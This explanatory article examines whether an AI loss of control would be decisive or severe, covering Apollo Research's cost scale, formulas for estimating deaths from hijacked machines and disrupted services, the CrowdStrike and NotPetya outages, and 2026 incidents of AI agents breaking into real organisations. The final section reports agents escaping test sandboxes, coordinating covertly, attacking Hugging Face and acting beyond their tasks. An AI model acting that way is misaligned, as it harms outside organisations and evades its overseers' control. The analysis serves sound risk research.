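# Would a loss of control over AI be decisive or only severe? How many people and systems a rogue AI could reach

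## What separates a decisive loss of control from a severe one?

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very hard or impossible. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced it. It has recently entered law. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, note in a survey of the subject that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical incidents that developers of the most advanced models should report, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, has a separate section on assessing the risk.

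*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, gave guidance on the definition. The report names three conditions that would have to occur together: a system capable enough to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. It sets aside passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens without any system trying to take it. This leaves the case of a rogue AI, a system that acts against the people responsible for it and resists attempts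 to stop it.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The definition covers both severe and decisive losses of control. A loss is severe if regaining control is extremely costly but people still manage it after great harm. It is decisive if people permanently lose the ability to regain control, regardless of how many have died. The 2026 wording includes both, whereas the 2025 edition of the same international report referred only to "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that the earlier wording left it unclear whether a hard, extremely costly but successful recovery would count as loss of control at all.

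*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts this split as the first level of its framework, then sorts incidents by cause and severity. The reason is practical. A plan for responding to an incident is useful only if recovery is possible, so all the work on incidents where it is impossible has to be done beforehand. Gruetzemacher adds in a footnote that an impossible recovery need not mean extinction or even catastrophe. It may mean a dystopia, or a world in which humanity survives at the margins, but the outcome lasts indefinitely.

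*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses "decisive" in a different sense, for an abrupt and overt takeover by an advanced AI. It contrasts this with an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. The distinction concerns the route and its speed, so either route could end in an outcome that is decisive in the sense above or in one that is only severe.

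### Deaths and recovery are different quantities

People who argue about rogue AI often conflate how many people it would harm with whether anyone could regain control afterwards. The two are related, but you can't infer one from the other.

A loss of control could kill a very large number of people without being decisive, if society could recover. The Black Death killed somewhere between 30% and 60% of the people in Europe, and European society survived. Stix and colleagues use it as a guide to estimate the cost of a scenario in which a hostile AI releases a contagious and lethal virus, and people need months or years to develop and distribute a vaccine. They assume, a little cautiously, that 25% to 35% of the world's population dies, which is 2 to 2.8 billion people. No event in recorded history has killed nearly that many. They still class the scenario as one that people could eventually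 contain, so it is severe rather than decisive.

The reverse case is a loss of control that kills few people but allows no recovery. The philosopher Leonard Dung uses the phrase "permanent disempowerment" for any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future, and he compares it to what humans have done to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees still exist, but they have no say in whether their forests survive. An AI that controlled the power grid, the payment systems and the armed forces, and that nobody could dislodge, would put people in a similar position even if it had killed hardly anyone. Whether an AI could get that far with few deaths is a separate dispute, and Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment. But the possibility is coherent, and a definition based only on deaths would exclude it.

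The remaining combinations are less puzzling. A loss of control can be small and brief, as when an AI coding agent recently wiped a company's production database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. At the other extreme, extinction is total and, by definition, permanent.

Deaths affect recovery only through their effect on the people who would have to carry it out. If an attack killed a million people scattered across the world, nearly every government, army, grid operator and data-centre engineer would still be there to respond. If the same number of deaths included most of the people able to shut down the relevant computers, the situation would be much worse. An estimate of deaths is therefore fairly indirect evidence of whether an outcome is decisive, and it needs a further argument about who is left and what they can still do.

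### Decisive strategic advantage

Much of the case for expecting a decisive outcome relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage. He defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

That is a high bar, and how high depends on how powerful everyone else is. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. According to the same entry, domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because a dominant power may have to be safe from every existing or future attack. During its monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945, for example, the United States could certainly have destroyed Soviet cities, but it is much less clear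 that a handful of bombs would have given it lasting control over a country that had just survived losing a huge stretch of territory and a large part of its army.

By definition, an agent with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to bring about a decisive outcome. But a decisive outcome doesn't require such an advantage. An AI might launch an attack that destroyed humanity along with the power stations and data centres the AI itself needed. The AI would not have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, since nobody would dominate the world afterwards, but the outcome would still be decisive because nobody would be left to regain control.

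Sotala (2019) argues in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that it may be unwise to focus only on world domination. He proposes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is a level of capability sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI that reached this threshold could do terrible harm and still lose, so reaching it makes a severe outcome possible but doesn't determine whether the outcome would be decisive.

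People have also long disagreed about whether any single AI could get so far ahead. In the scenario associated with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one project builds an AI that rapidly improves its own intelligence and leaves everyone else behind. Kokotajlo had often heard people dismiss this as very unrealistic because it relies on a sudden jump in capability. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that someone could still gain a decisive lead even if AI improves gradually (a "soft takeoff"). Kokotajlo calls this an argument by analogy to historical examples, and at best one argument among many, so it should not carry much weight alone. But it does challenge the often unstated assumption that if progress is gradual, nobody will get decisively ahead.

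In Gruetzemacher's use of Bostrom's concept, an AI's advantage is relative to the defenders as well as to rival AIs. If people prepare well enough, for instance by making sure that humans can physically shut down energy infrastructure, an AI that would otherwise have had a decisive advantage no longer has one, and the scenario moves from "impossible" to "extremely costly". On this view, whether a loss of control is decisive or only severe depends partly on what people build beforehand, so the outcome could differ between societies facing the same AI.

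### Apollo Research's three degrees

The *Loss of Control Playbook*, which Stix and colleagues published in November 2025, is the most systematic attempt so far to put loss-of-control scenarios on a single scale. They started with 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and counted a passage as a scenario only if it explained in some detail how events would lead to the outcome, either as a story or as a closely reasoned argument. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, taken from the European code of practice, a bill before the US Senate, the 2025 edition of the international safety report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. Only 12 of those 40 described an outcome concrete enough for them to estimate its economic cost.

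They wanted a cost for every scenario so they could place it on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish stopping the AI from doing anything further from stopping a process it has already started, such as a virus that keeps spreading after someone has switched off the system that released it. They use dollars as a proxy for both axes because events that hurt more people tend to cost more, and so do events that take longer to interrupt, as studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions suggest.

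They derive three degrees from the resulting chart. "Deviation" covers harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily, like the wiped database. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and their standard example is human extinction. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a $1 billion threshold in a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least that much in losses. They chose $550 trillion for the top of the scale. They found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe in the literature, and they say this upper boundary is only illustrative.

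The formula that turns a cost into a position on either axis is

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The denominator is about 14.74. A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. For $1.4 billion, the logarithm is 9.146, and dividing it by 14.74 gives a score of about 62. For $10 billion, the logarithm is exactly 10 and the score is about 68. Every tenfold increase in cost adds the same 6.8 points, whether from $10 to $100 or from $10 trillion to $100 trillion.

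Applied to the central cost estimates for the 12 scenarios, the formula gives these scores:

| Outcome of the scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | 100 | Strict |
| Pandemic that kills 2 to 2.8 billion people | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Decades of economic dislocation after a shutdown of automated industry | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
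| Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| Security AI that locks administrators out of critical systems | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| Conflict between the United States and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| Three months of partial blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| Rise in anxiety caused by an email assistant | $6.3 billion | 66 | Bounded |
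| Theft of billions of dollars by an AI that copies itself | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |

Stix and colleagues admit that their prices are rough. For the security AI, they imagined Hurricanes Sandy and Maria striking the whole of the United States at once, which gave a range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. For extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth ($487 trillion) with an older estimate of $600 trillion based on $50,000 per life. That estimate implies 12 billion people, while their pandemic calculation uses the same value per life with a population of 8 billion. These problems don't matter very much because the scale is logarithmic. For example, repricing extinction at $400 trillion (8 billion lives at $50,000 each) would lower its score by about one point.

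A more serious problem for telling a decisive outcome from a severe one appears in a footnote. Persistence proved too hard to estimate separately in dollars, so the paper uses the same figure for persistence as for severity and describes the two as "quasi-equivalent" for the scenarios in question. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes and falls on the chart's diagonal. The chart cannot show a harm that is enormous but reversible, or one that is small but permanent, which are the cases where severity and persistence differ.

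The pandemic scores 96 for persistence, close to extinction's 100, although people recover from the pandemic and nobody recovers from extinction. The scale can also rate a permanent outcome too low. A takeover that killed 1,000 people, left the economy running and could never be undone would score 52, because at $50,000 a life the deaths come to $50 million. That is ten points below the $1.4 billion line, among the deviations that people can contain easily. The study avoids this misclassification by leaving human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain. This is understandable, since everything it plots needs a price, but it excludes a bloodless decisive outcome before anything is measured. Dung's "permanent disempowerment" stays in the list only because the study prices it as extinction. The study does the same with a scenario by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who calls extinction one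 salient route to disempowering humans.

The four extinctions among the 12 scenarios also do not imply a one-in-three chance of extinction. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, and they warn that extinction may be over-represented because its harm is easy to estimate, since everything is lost. The other 28 scenarios were excluded because they lacked a usable estimate, and it is unknown how many of those end in recovery. The 12 show that writers who describe a loss of control concretely mostly describe one that people survive and eventually contain, which is only weak evidence of what would happen in reality.

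Two of the chart's 12 entries are more informative when read together, because they are two endings to the same scenario. In a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, a "production web" of automated companies keeps running after people can no longer direct it, and people must agree when and how to physically stop it. In the best case, they shut it down but then endure decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. In the worst case, humanity perishes before it can mount a coordinated defence. The machines and their initial reach are the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether people act together in time.

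## How does a count of machines become an estimate of deaths?

A count of connected machines is usually far larger than the number of people those machines could kill. An attacker could command only some of them, and at any moment many of those would be parked, switched off, or have nobody nearby. Two formulas make these reductions explicit. One covers machines that injure people directly, such as cars and industrial robots. The other covers services people depend on, such as electricity and water, where people die because the service stops.

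### Machines that injure people directly

deaths = machines connected × share reachable at once × share in a dangerous state × deaths per such machine before someone stops it

Exposure is the number of machines with a connection that an attacker might use. Sales figures and registration records often give a fairly good estimate of it. It is an upper limit because it includes machines such as a car that only reports its location, even if no message sent to the car could turn the steering wheel.

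The share reachable at once, or the attacker's reach, is the part of the exposure that the attacker could command at one time. Timing matters because someone who breaks into 1,000 machines over a year, but loses each one after a day, controls about three on an average day.

The share in a dangerous state is the fraction of those machines that could hurt somebody at that moment. It excludes parked cars and robot arms in empty factories. The share changes with the hour, and an attacker able to wait could strike when it is high, so a daily average may be too low.

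Deaths per machine is also an average, normally well below one because most crashes and most blows from machines don't kill. It depends partly on the time to shutdown, since a machine that keeps moving among people can keep harming them, while a crashed car has usually done all the harm it can.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 10 million connected machines of some kind, 5% of them are in a dangerous state at the moment of attack, and each dangerous machine causes 0.02 deaths on average (one death for every 50 machines). The table shows how the estimated deaths change when only the reachable share changes.

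| Share reachable at once | Machines commanded | In a dangerous state | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 |

The formula only multiplies its factors, so a tenfold change in any of them changes the estimate tenfold. Reach has the largest effect on the estimate because it can vary the most.

### The common flaw

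In the example, 5% of the machines are in a dangerous state, so that share could rise at most twentyfold. A careful count of the connected machines might be wrong by a factor of two or three. Reach, the share of those machines the attacker commands, could be almost anything. An attacker that has to break into each machine separately, and gets into 100 of the 10 million, commands 0.001% of them. With the example's other numbers unchanged, the estimate is 0.1 deaths. If the attacker commanded all the machines, it would be 100,000 times higher, at 10,000 deaths.

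To get from 100 machines to millions, an attacker needs a flaw that many machines share, so that they can fail together. The machines might run identical software or get their updates from the same supplier. Without such a flaw, more effort is unlikely to be enough.

A shared flaw also changes the range of likely outcomes, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that the 10 million machines come from 1,000 manufacturers, 10,000 from each, and that the attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into any one manufacturer's machines. If every manufacturer writes its own software and the chances are independent, the attacker will break into the machines of about ten manufacturers, which is 100,000 machines and about 100 deaths. The chance that it breaks into the machines of more than 20 manufacturers is well under 1%.

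Now suppose that all 1,000 manufacturers buy the same component from one supplier, and the attacker has a 1% chance of compromising it. The average is still 100 deaths, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that the attacker controls every manufacturer's machines and 10,000 people die. That worst case matters for judging how bad a loss of control could get, and it exists only because the manufacturers share a component.

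The number of brands is a poor guide to safety, because ten competing brands may depend on one supplier, and a single brand may have sold several generations of machines that share little software.

People can also know about a common flaw and leave it unfixed. A case study from Columbia University's international affairs school (Columbia SIPA, 2022) describes WannaCry, a self-spreading program that exploited a flaw in Windows in May 2017. It infected up to 10,000 computers an hour, disrupted Britain's National Health Service and caused about $4 billion in losses. Microsoft had already released a fix for newer versions of Windows, but millions of systems still lacked the updates even after the publicity.

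### Services that people depend on

deaths = people served × days without service × excess deaths per person per day

Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected for the same place and season. The word "excess" is needed because some people who die during a blackout would have died that week anyway.

The death rate doesn't stay constant. Hospitals have generators, households have some food and water, and pharmacies have stock, so a failure may kill almost nobody on the first day. *When disasters strike the emergency department*, a case series and narrative review, describes hospital power failures as relatively common, and as disasters only when the auxiliary supply also fails. The rate climbs as the reserves run out, so the formula needs a new rate for each day, and the total is the sum of the daily results.

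Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 million people lose a service, and that the excess death rate is one per million on the first day, two per million on the second, and so on. After 10 days the rates add up to 55 per million, or 550 deaths. After 100 days they add up to 5,050 per million, or 50,500 deaths. An outage ten times as long therefore causes about 92 times as many deaths, when a constant rate would cause only ten times as many. In real blackouts the death rate rises faster at some times and slower at others, but it still rises overall, so an estimate that applies the death rate from a two-day blackout to a two-month one will probably be much too low.

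Both formulas therefore depend on time. For machines that injure people directly, it is the time until people stop the machines. For services, it is the time until people stop the attack and get the service running again, and the repair may take far longer than stopping the attack. If an attack is still spreading, stopping it sooner also limits how many machines it reaches. At WannaCry's top rate, the worm would have reached 60,000 computers if stopped after six hours and 480,000 if stopped after two days.

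### Why sector totals can't simply be added

Adding up separate death estimates for cars, power, water and hospitals could give a total that is too high or too low.

The estimate of deaths could be too high because it counts the same deaths more than once. A long blackout also stops water pumps and hospital equipment. If a patient dies when a ventilator loses power, that death belongs in both the estimate for power and the estimate for hospitals, so adding the two counts it twice.

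Adding up death tolls also assumes that the attacker succeeds everywhere at once. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success in each of five sectors. If the five chances are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all five is 1 in 100,000. If all five sectors depend on one supplier, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10. The five death tolls add up to the same total in both cases, so the total doesn't show how likely the combined disaster is.

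On the other hand, failures that happen together can do more harm than they would separately. For example, ambulances can't take crash victims to a hospital that has closed. There is good evidence of such spillovers for financial losses, if not for deaths. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) traces how losses from a 2017 cyberattack (NotPetya, described below) passed from the companies it hit to their customers. It reports a fourfold amplification of the initial drop in profits, with larger losses for customers that had fewer alternative suppliers. Counting only the companies hit directly would have missed most of the damage, but adding a spillover multiplier to estimates of each industry's total losses would have counted some of it twice.

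A better approach is to take one scenario at a time, decide what fails together, and count each death once.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American cybersecurity company whose Falcon software monitors business computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world. Although this was an accident, it is a clear example of a single flaw shared by many machines.

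The usual figure for the number of affected machines is 8.5 million. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published the day after the crash, gave this as a current estimate and said it was less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft was well placed to make the estimate, but crash reports can't confirm it. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) points out that these reports cover only a subset of the affected machines, because Microsoft collects only a sample of them, from customers who choose to send them.

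Less than 1% of Windows machines failed, and Microsoft attributes the scale of the damage to the many CrowdStrike customers that run critical services. A percentage of all Windows machines is the wrong measure of reach when the failures are concentrated in airlines, banks and hospitals.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The update did not affect computers that came online after that, or Macs and Linux machines. If the 8.5 million figure is right, it reached an average of about 6.5 million machines an hour, roughly 650 times WannaCry's top speed. WannaCry had to spread from one computer to the next, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had already agreed to accept whatever the company sent.

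CrowdStrike had not released this kind of update in stages. It now does, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). An update goes first to a small group and then to successively larger ones, with time in between to spot problems and reverse the update. In the formula, a staged release lowers the share reachable at once.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but repair took days because someone generally had to get to each computer and fix it by hand. The company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, compared with the week before the update. That comparison includes machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still down on 24 July must have been larger than the remaining 3% or so. Most American airlines were flying normally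 again fairly soon, but Delta cancelled over 7,000 flights and did not recover until 25 July.

The best evidence on hospitals comes from scans of their internet-facing systems. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 disrupted services they examined, they classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring fetuses. For the 52 hospital organisations whose patient-record connections went down, the median outage lasted 5.1 hours. CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*. The company objected that the researchers hadn't checked whether the affected systems ran its software, and hadn't allowed for a separate outage of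 Microsoft's cloud at about the same time. That is a fair complaint about the exact number, but only a very large error would make the disruption to hospitals small.

Nobody knows how many people died because of the outage, and no count has been published. Tully and colleagues didn't measure harm to patients. An article from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, says it is likely that some people died or suffered lasting harm, and an IT executive told Communications of the ACM that the outage "cost lives", but neither gives a number. More than 8,000 people die in the United States on an ordinary day, so even a few dozen extra deaths would be hard to find in national statistics. The lack of a count therefore rules out little more than a disaster on the scale of a war or a pandemic.

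The toll was not obviously large, partly because people had other ways to work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024), emergency call centres in Phoenix and Portland lost their computerised dispatch systems but kept handling calls manually. Emergency calling itself had problems in Alaska and in Middletown, Ohio, so Alaska's state troopers and Middletown's police gave out alternative phone numbers. These workarounds depended on the telephone networks, which stayed up. They would have been much less useful if an attack had taken down the phones too.

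### NotPetya, 2017

NotPetya was a destructive program that spread in June 2017 from the servers of a small Ukrainian software company. It demanded a ransom, probably as a cover, but its main purpose was to damage Ukrainian organisations by making their data unrecoverable. According to *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry by the NATO-associated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, multinational companies with offices in Ukraine then found their networks infected worldwide. Fortune (2018) reported that Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denied it.

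There is no good worldwide count of the machines to compare with Microsoft's 8.5 million. The clearest figures come from the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Its chairman said that this would normally take six months and that staff did it in ten days, according to Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*. The attack affected loading and unloading at 76 of the company's ports, but the chairman said volume fell by only 20% while Maersk worked almost without computers, as CIO Dive reported. The services formula should account for such partial losses, because losing a fifth of a service for ten days is closer to losing all of it for two days than for ten.

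An FBI official put NotPetya's toll at 300 victims and $10 billion in damage, Paula Reed Ward reported for TribLive. The $10 billion is a rough government estimate, but some of the individual losses are easier to check. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* gives nearly $1 billion for three victims. Ward's report lists $500 million for a pharmaceutical company, $400 million for the delivery company TNT Express and about $2 million for Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital system, which adds up to about $902 million. ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* reported a lower estimate for the CrowdStrike outage, although it probably hit many more machines. NotPetya destroyed data, whereas the CrowdStrike machines mostly needed a file removed.

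NotPetya took down Heritage Valley's critical systems for cardiology, radiology, nuclear medicine and surgery for about a week, and its administrative systems for a month. It also took radiation monitoring at Chernobyl offline. Such failures could kill people, but the official figures for the attack are all in money and include no deaths.

### What an adversary would change

The CrowdStrike outage and the NotPetya attack are good evidence that millions of machines, or a global company's whole network, can fail together within hours. They are much weaker evidence about how many machines a rogue AI could use as weapons, because nearly all of the affected computers just stopped working. Reach counts the machines an attacker can command, and it is harder to control a machine than to crash it. Neither event helps much in estimating the share of machines in a dangerous state or the deaths per machine,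 since a frozen office computer can't injure people the way a moving vehicle can.

Recovery from an attack by a rogue AI would probably take longer than these recovery times suggest. CrowdStrike withdrew the update and helped with the repairs. NotPetya had an enemy behind it, but that enemy did not adapt to each step as Maersk rebuilt its network. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint article on the CrowdStrike incident, reports that when a successful attack forces hospitals onto backup procedures, the disruption lasts upwards of 24 days on average. That is more than 100 times the 5.1-hour median that Tully and colleagues found. The first figure is an average for whole hospitals and the second is a median for one type of connection, so the true ratio may be a good deal smaller, though an opponent would probably still slow recovery.

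Suppose that people repair 10% of the broken machines every day. If nobody breaks them again, half are working within a week and nearly all within two months. If an adversary also retakes 10% of the working machines every day, the share out of action settles at one half for as long as both sides keep going. These rates are invented too, but in general the share settles at a/(a + b), where a is the daily rate of retaking and b is the daily rate of repair. In the CrowdStrike and NotPetya recoveries, a was effectively zero. With a rogue AI it might not be, unless people could cut the AI off first. If it were above zero, the number of days without service would depend more on how soon people could stop the AI from undoing repairs than on how fast engineers could reinstall computers.

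## How far have AI agents reached without permission so far?

An AI agent is a model that can take actions as well as write text, for example by running programs or filling in web forms. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their agents had got into other organisations' computers without permission. These incidents are probably the best evidence on two quantities in the formulas above, the number of machines an AI system has commanded and the time people took to notice.

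Most of the incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a developer asks a model to break into a practice target. The developer usually turns off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure everything the model can do. The tests are meant to take place in a sealed environment, but in these incidents either somebody had left the environment open or the agents got out.

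### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them began communicating through an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three work with METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, and spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records.

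The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They went from one server to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents also used an account at an unnamed company and took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service.

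Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. It cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, and its staff connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July.

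That is nine days from the start of the attack, but OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and one of its teams noticed some of this around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents were so active that they knocked out an internal service. OpenAI investigated, closed the weakness it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The victim discovered the attack in about two days and OpenAI in nine, or 55 counting from when its agents first reached the internet.

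OpenAI took longer still to shut everything down. It began stopping the tests on 19 July, the same day that agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible, but it later found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

The two days that Hugging Face needed are also an imperfect measurement. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably killed them. Activity had already fallen a long way by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest. If the coordinators had kept running, the agents might have got further before the lockout.

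### The cases that came to light afterwards

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had ended in unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, four runs reached the same company and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, code from a model called Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of the 15 belonged to one of the three organisations. Anthropic doesn't say who owned the other 14, so more than three organisations may well have been affected.

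Anthropic found all three incidents within about a day of starting to look. But the earliest dated from April, at least 12 weeks earlier, and the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems and changed something there. Google confirmed on 18 September, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Both companies had been working with Irregular, the outside testing firm also involved in Anthropic's first three incidents. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* explains that Anthropic, Meta and Google all traced their cases to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. Three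 competing developers relied on one supplier and their models got out in much the same way, so this is a common flaw in the sense used above, except that it lay in the containment.

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent got into the government's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, along with three other government systems, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. The agent was supposed to be researching public spending on health and was not taking part in a hacking test. The portal holds only aggregate figures, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

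OpenAI said in September that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and that it had found no evidence of a compromise. The Wall Street Journal described such visits as hacking, according to Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control*. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported failed attempts on Library and Archives Canada in May and June, though it could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

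Some of the later disclosures are more strange than harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where a filter marked it as spam. Another Claude model obtained aggregate vote counts from Georgia that nobody had asked it to get, after more than a million people there had voted early. It did not alter any election data.

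By early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The count is not limited to successful break-ins, because OpenAI sends these notices wherever its agents may have bypassed a security control, impaired a service or otherwise affected a site. Some of the damage was limited to wiki edits that someone had to clean up. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still working through roughly 50 petabytes of data, so the total will probably rise. OpenAI considers the Hugging Face attack the most severe case it has found so far.

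The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 122 runs with access to the live internet. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. That rate is much higher than Anthropic's one in 23,500, but the two aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counted only break-ins to real systems, and an action can be unsanctioned without being a break-in.

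The table compares the main cases. For Google and Meta, the last column gives the date of public confirmation, which may be later than when the company found out.

| Case | Agents or runs | What they reached | Reported harm | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | About 700 agents | 41 servers, plus customer accounts at two other companies | Private data, credentials and four code repositories taken | Hugging Face within about 2 days; OpenAI after 9 days |
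| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April | 6 runs | 3 organisations; code ran on 15 systems | Credentials taken, several hundred database rows exposed | Anthropic, at least 12 weeks after the first |
| Google's Gemini, May | One model | 3 companies | Unauthorised access | Google confirmed it about 4 months later |
| Meta's model | One model | 1 company | Changes to internal systems | Meta confirmed it on 5 August |
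| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | One agent | The portal and 3 other government systems | No personal data accessed | OpenAI in August; government told after 84 days |
| Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | Suspected AI agents | Nothing, as far as is known | None found | Transluce, which reported it 123 days after the first attempt |
| Philadelphia police website, 18 July | One model | One web form | A false tip, filtered as spam | Anthropic disclosed it after 83 days |
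| UK AI Security Institute's tests | 10 of 122 runs | Real people and organisations | 19 unsanctioned actions | The Institute |

### How reassuring is the small reach?

The numbers are reassuring in one sense. The largest counts of machines in the table are 41 and 15, while the faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million. The accounts of the cases in the table mention no injury, death or physical damage, as you would expect when nearly all the machines were servers, websites and databases. The share of machines in a dangerous state, which is a term in the formula for machines that injure people directly, was close to zero.

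People also regained control every time. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None of the cases in the table meets the international safety report's definition of that term, because regaining control was not extremely costly. No reported losses were large enough to move any of them past a "deviation" on Apollo Research's scale, and none became the kind of rogue-AI crisis that the research organisation RAND has simulated.

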